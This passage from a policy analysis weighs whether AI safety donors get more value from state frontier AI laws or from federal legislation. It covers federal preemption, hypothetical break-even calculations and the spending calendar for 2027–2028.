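Leicht's best reply is that although the offer had improved, Congress had not enacted any version of it by early December. The federal safety rules had also shrunk along with the preemption. The June draft would have required licensed assessors for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill requires them only for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It also dropped the $100 million a year for CAISI and, as ARI complained, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The sponsors were cutting a much larger package down to something they could pass, so the fight over preemption may not have caused these losses.

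The evidence is mixed on whether the ads frightened legislators. All six members who released the draft also sponsored the July bill. LegiScan lists no other sponsors, but many bills attract few sponsors in the months before an election. Representative Scott Peters, one of the six, told Jay Obernolte's office that advice from researchers and advocates had improved the bill, so it is unclear how much the ads contributed.

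Whether to accept a deal depends on what would happen without it. Let *S* be the value of relying on state laws, *A* the value of the deal on offer, *B* the value of a better deal, and *q* the chance of getting that better deal by waiting. If *B* is greater than *S*, waiting is the better choice when

*q* > (*A* − *S*) ÷ (*B* − *S*).

With invented values of 0.3 for state laws, 0.4 for the deal and 0.8 for a better one, a donor should wait if the chance of the better deal exceeds 20 percent. Bullock judged that the June draft would do more harm than good. If that is right, *A* is lower than *S*, and rejecting the draft was right even if nothing better ever came. Leicht's case requires the draft to be better than the state laws it would replace, including those that states would have passed during the freeze. This judgment matters more if Congress rarely repeals its laws, because a weak federal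 law could then also last for decades. Bullock feared that the June draft would lock in an inadequate framework.

### A break-even calculation

The formula for value per dollar can show how long a state law would have to survive to justify its cost. Every number in this example is hypothetical.

A $2 million campaign raises the chance that a large state passes a frontier AI law by 10 percentage points. The law has a strength of 0.5 and a reach of 0.9. A $20 million campaign raises the chance of a federal law by 2 points, and that law has a strength of 1, a reach of 1 and a survival of 0.95. For each $1 million, the two campaigns produce:

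State: (10 ÷ 2) × 0.5 × 0.9 × *survival* = 2.25 × *survival*

Congress: (2 ÷ 20) × 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.095

The state campaign is the better choice if its law stays in force for more than 0.095 ÷ 2.25, or about 4 percent, of the period considered. Over ten years, that is about five months, so even a donor who was certain that Congress would preempt the law after a year should choose the state campaign.

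If the state campaign adds only 1 point, the law has to survive for about 42 percent of the period, or a little over four years.

| Change to the example | Survival the state law needs |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Federal law has a survival of 0.5 | 2% |
| State campaign costs $10 million | 21% |
| State law has a strength of 0.1 | 21% |
| Federal campaign adds 10 points | 21% |
| State law has a reach of 0.1 because another state's law already covers most developers | 38% |
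| State campaign adds 1 point | 42% |
| State campaign adds 1 point and the law has a strength of 0.1 | More than 100%, so Congress wins |

Whether the money would change the vote often matters more than the chance of preemption, which gets most of the attention in this debate. Reasonable estimates of the chance that a state law survives might run from 0.5 to 0.9, less than a factor of two. A state campaign could raise a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points when the sponsor is one vote short, or by almost nothing when the White House is determined to stop the bill, as in Nebraska. A donor can often learn more by asking legislators and the governor's staff where a bill stands than by refining a forecast about Congress.

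Strength is nearly as uncertain. A state law's strength might be 0.1 or lower if the largest developers would have followed its rules anyway. Bullock questions whether Illinois can oversee auditors, which is a reason to score a state's audit rule below a federal one, but this concern matters little for a requirement to publish a document.

The 2-point federal gain is at least as hard to defend, because Congress has never passed a frontier AI law to base an estimate on. If $20 million adds only 0.2 points, a state law needs to survive for less than 1 percent of the period.

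### How each level changes the value of the other

The calculation treats state and federal spending as competing uses of money, but some federal spending makes state laws more valuable. Suppose state laws together achieve 30% of what the best possible law would, and Congress might preempt them all without replacing them. Reducing the chance of preemption by 1 percentage point saves, in expectation, 0.3% of the best law's effect. If states strengthen their laws and the total rises to 40%, the same federal work saves a third more for the same money.

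State allies can also help in Washington. State senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the June letter against the draft's preemption clause, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. Axios counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signers. A Washington lobbying firm would struggle to assemble such an evenly divided group, and many of the signers have their own bills to protect. In an article on earlier preemption fights over health, safety and the environment, The American Prospect concluded that advocates have to work at both the state and federal levels.

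A new state law can also put older ones at risk, because it gives companies another reason to ask Congress for preemption. If the chance of full preemption is 20 percent, state laws worth 0.3 have an expected value of 0.24. A new law that raises their total value to 0.35 is worth passing unless it increases the chance of preemption by more than about 11 points. If the new law nearly copies an existing one and adds only 0.01, an increase of less than 3 points is enough to make it harmful. Safety groups should therefore be more willing to risk a backlash for a major new protection than for a fourth version of SB 53.

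It is unclear how much state laws provoke preemption. The House passed the moratorium four months before California enacted the first frontier AI law, so the companies and their allies did not need such a law to justify preemption. States can also limit the risk by using California's definitions and deadlines and adding only the duty they care about, which gives companies less evidence that state laws conflict.

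The midterms gave Democrats control of the Senate from January, so preemption without safety rules is unlikely to pass, and helping to elect another senator who opposes it would reduce the chance only slightly. The greater danger is that many Democrats will accept a deal that imposes weak federal duties or preempts more state law than they realize. To prevent that, money is probably better spent on lobbyists and lawyers who can explain a clause before the committee votes on it than on campaign ads.

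### What money can do in 2027 and 2028

Axios expected a Democratic House to set aside Trahan's compromise and write its own framework, with tougher rules and fewer concessions on preemption. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Leicht doubted that a bill from one party could pass the Senate. Much of the federal spending in 2027 may therefore go toward preparing for a law that takes effect in 2029 or later.

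Delay lowers the value of the federal option for anyone who thinks the next few years matter most. If the relevant period is 2027 to 2031 and a federal law cannot begin until 2029, the law would cover at most three of the five years. The break-even survival then falls from 4 percent to about 2.5 percent in the original example, and from 42 percent to about 25 percent with a 1-point state gain.

State spending also depends on the election calendar. California and New York hold no regular legislative elections in 2027, so most spending there that year will go to lobbying. California's legislature will be considering its first bills under a new governor, whose views on stronger frontier AI rules will matter as much as any committee vote. California holds its primary in March in presidential years, so legislative candidates will need money by autumn 2027. A fund for state primaries that starts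 in 2028 would miss most of the period when early money is most useful.

New organizations also need time before they can spend well. Leicht expected AI company employees to become rich when their employers went public, but to find few groups in Washington that could use their money. Experienced political staff are scarce, and people are suspicious of groups without a track record. He advised future donors to tell candidates and organizers early what they would support, so that someone could start building groups before the money arrived.

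### How much the states can absorb

A donor with $50,000 can pay for a meaningful share of a state lobbying campaign, but there are too few equally good campaigns for a donor to spend $50 million this way. A strong opportunity needs a capable sponsor, an achievable majority, a governor who might sign, and companies that would have to comply. Few Republican states are likely to meet those conditions while the White House opposes such bills. In 2027, the best prospects may be a few improvements to existing laws, such as a broader definition of a reportable incident in California, and perhaps laws in one or two more states.

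Eth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that each additional dollar spent on a primary achieves less, because early spending introduces a candidate to voters, while later spending has to persuade people who already know the candidate. He expected Leading the Future and Public First to be large enough to use up the easiest opportunities. His argument concerned federal races, but returns should diminish sooner in state races, which are smaller.

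Large sums can also attract opponents. Leicht argues that rivals can easily attack safety money when it comes from a few similar groups, and he wants many independent groups with different politics. In July, Public First Action promised $15 million to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But the same network controls that money, so it does not give donors the independent alternatives Leicht wants. State groups with local leaders might provide them if donors let those leaders make their own decisions.

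Good state opportunities are scarce, which can reverse the answer for a large budget. The next example, also hypothetical, uses a survival of 0.6 for state laws and ranks four uses of money by value per $1 million.

| Use of money | How much it can absorb | Calculation per $1 million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong law in a large state | $2 million | (10 ÷ 2) × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Same law in a second state, adding a reach of 0.1 | $2 million | (10 ÷ 2) × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 | 0.15 |
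| Cutting the chance of preemption by 2 points, to protect existing laws worth 0.3 | $5 million | (2 ÷ 5) × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Federal law | $20 million or more | (2 ÷ 20) × 1 × 1 × 0.95 | 0.095 |

A donor with $2 million should put all of it into the first state. A donor with $20 million should spend $4 million on the two states, $5 million on blocking preemption and the remaining $11 million on a federal law. That sends 80 percent of the larger budget to Washington, although the best state campaign is 14 times as productive as the federal one. The split assumes that $11 million buys 11/20 of the benefit of the full federal campaign. If a federal campaign achieves nothing below some minimum size, the donor would do better to find partners or keep the $11 million until another strong state bill appears.
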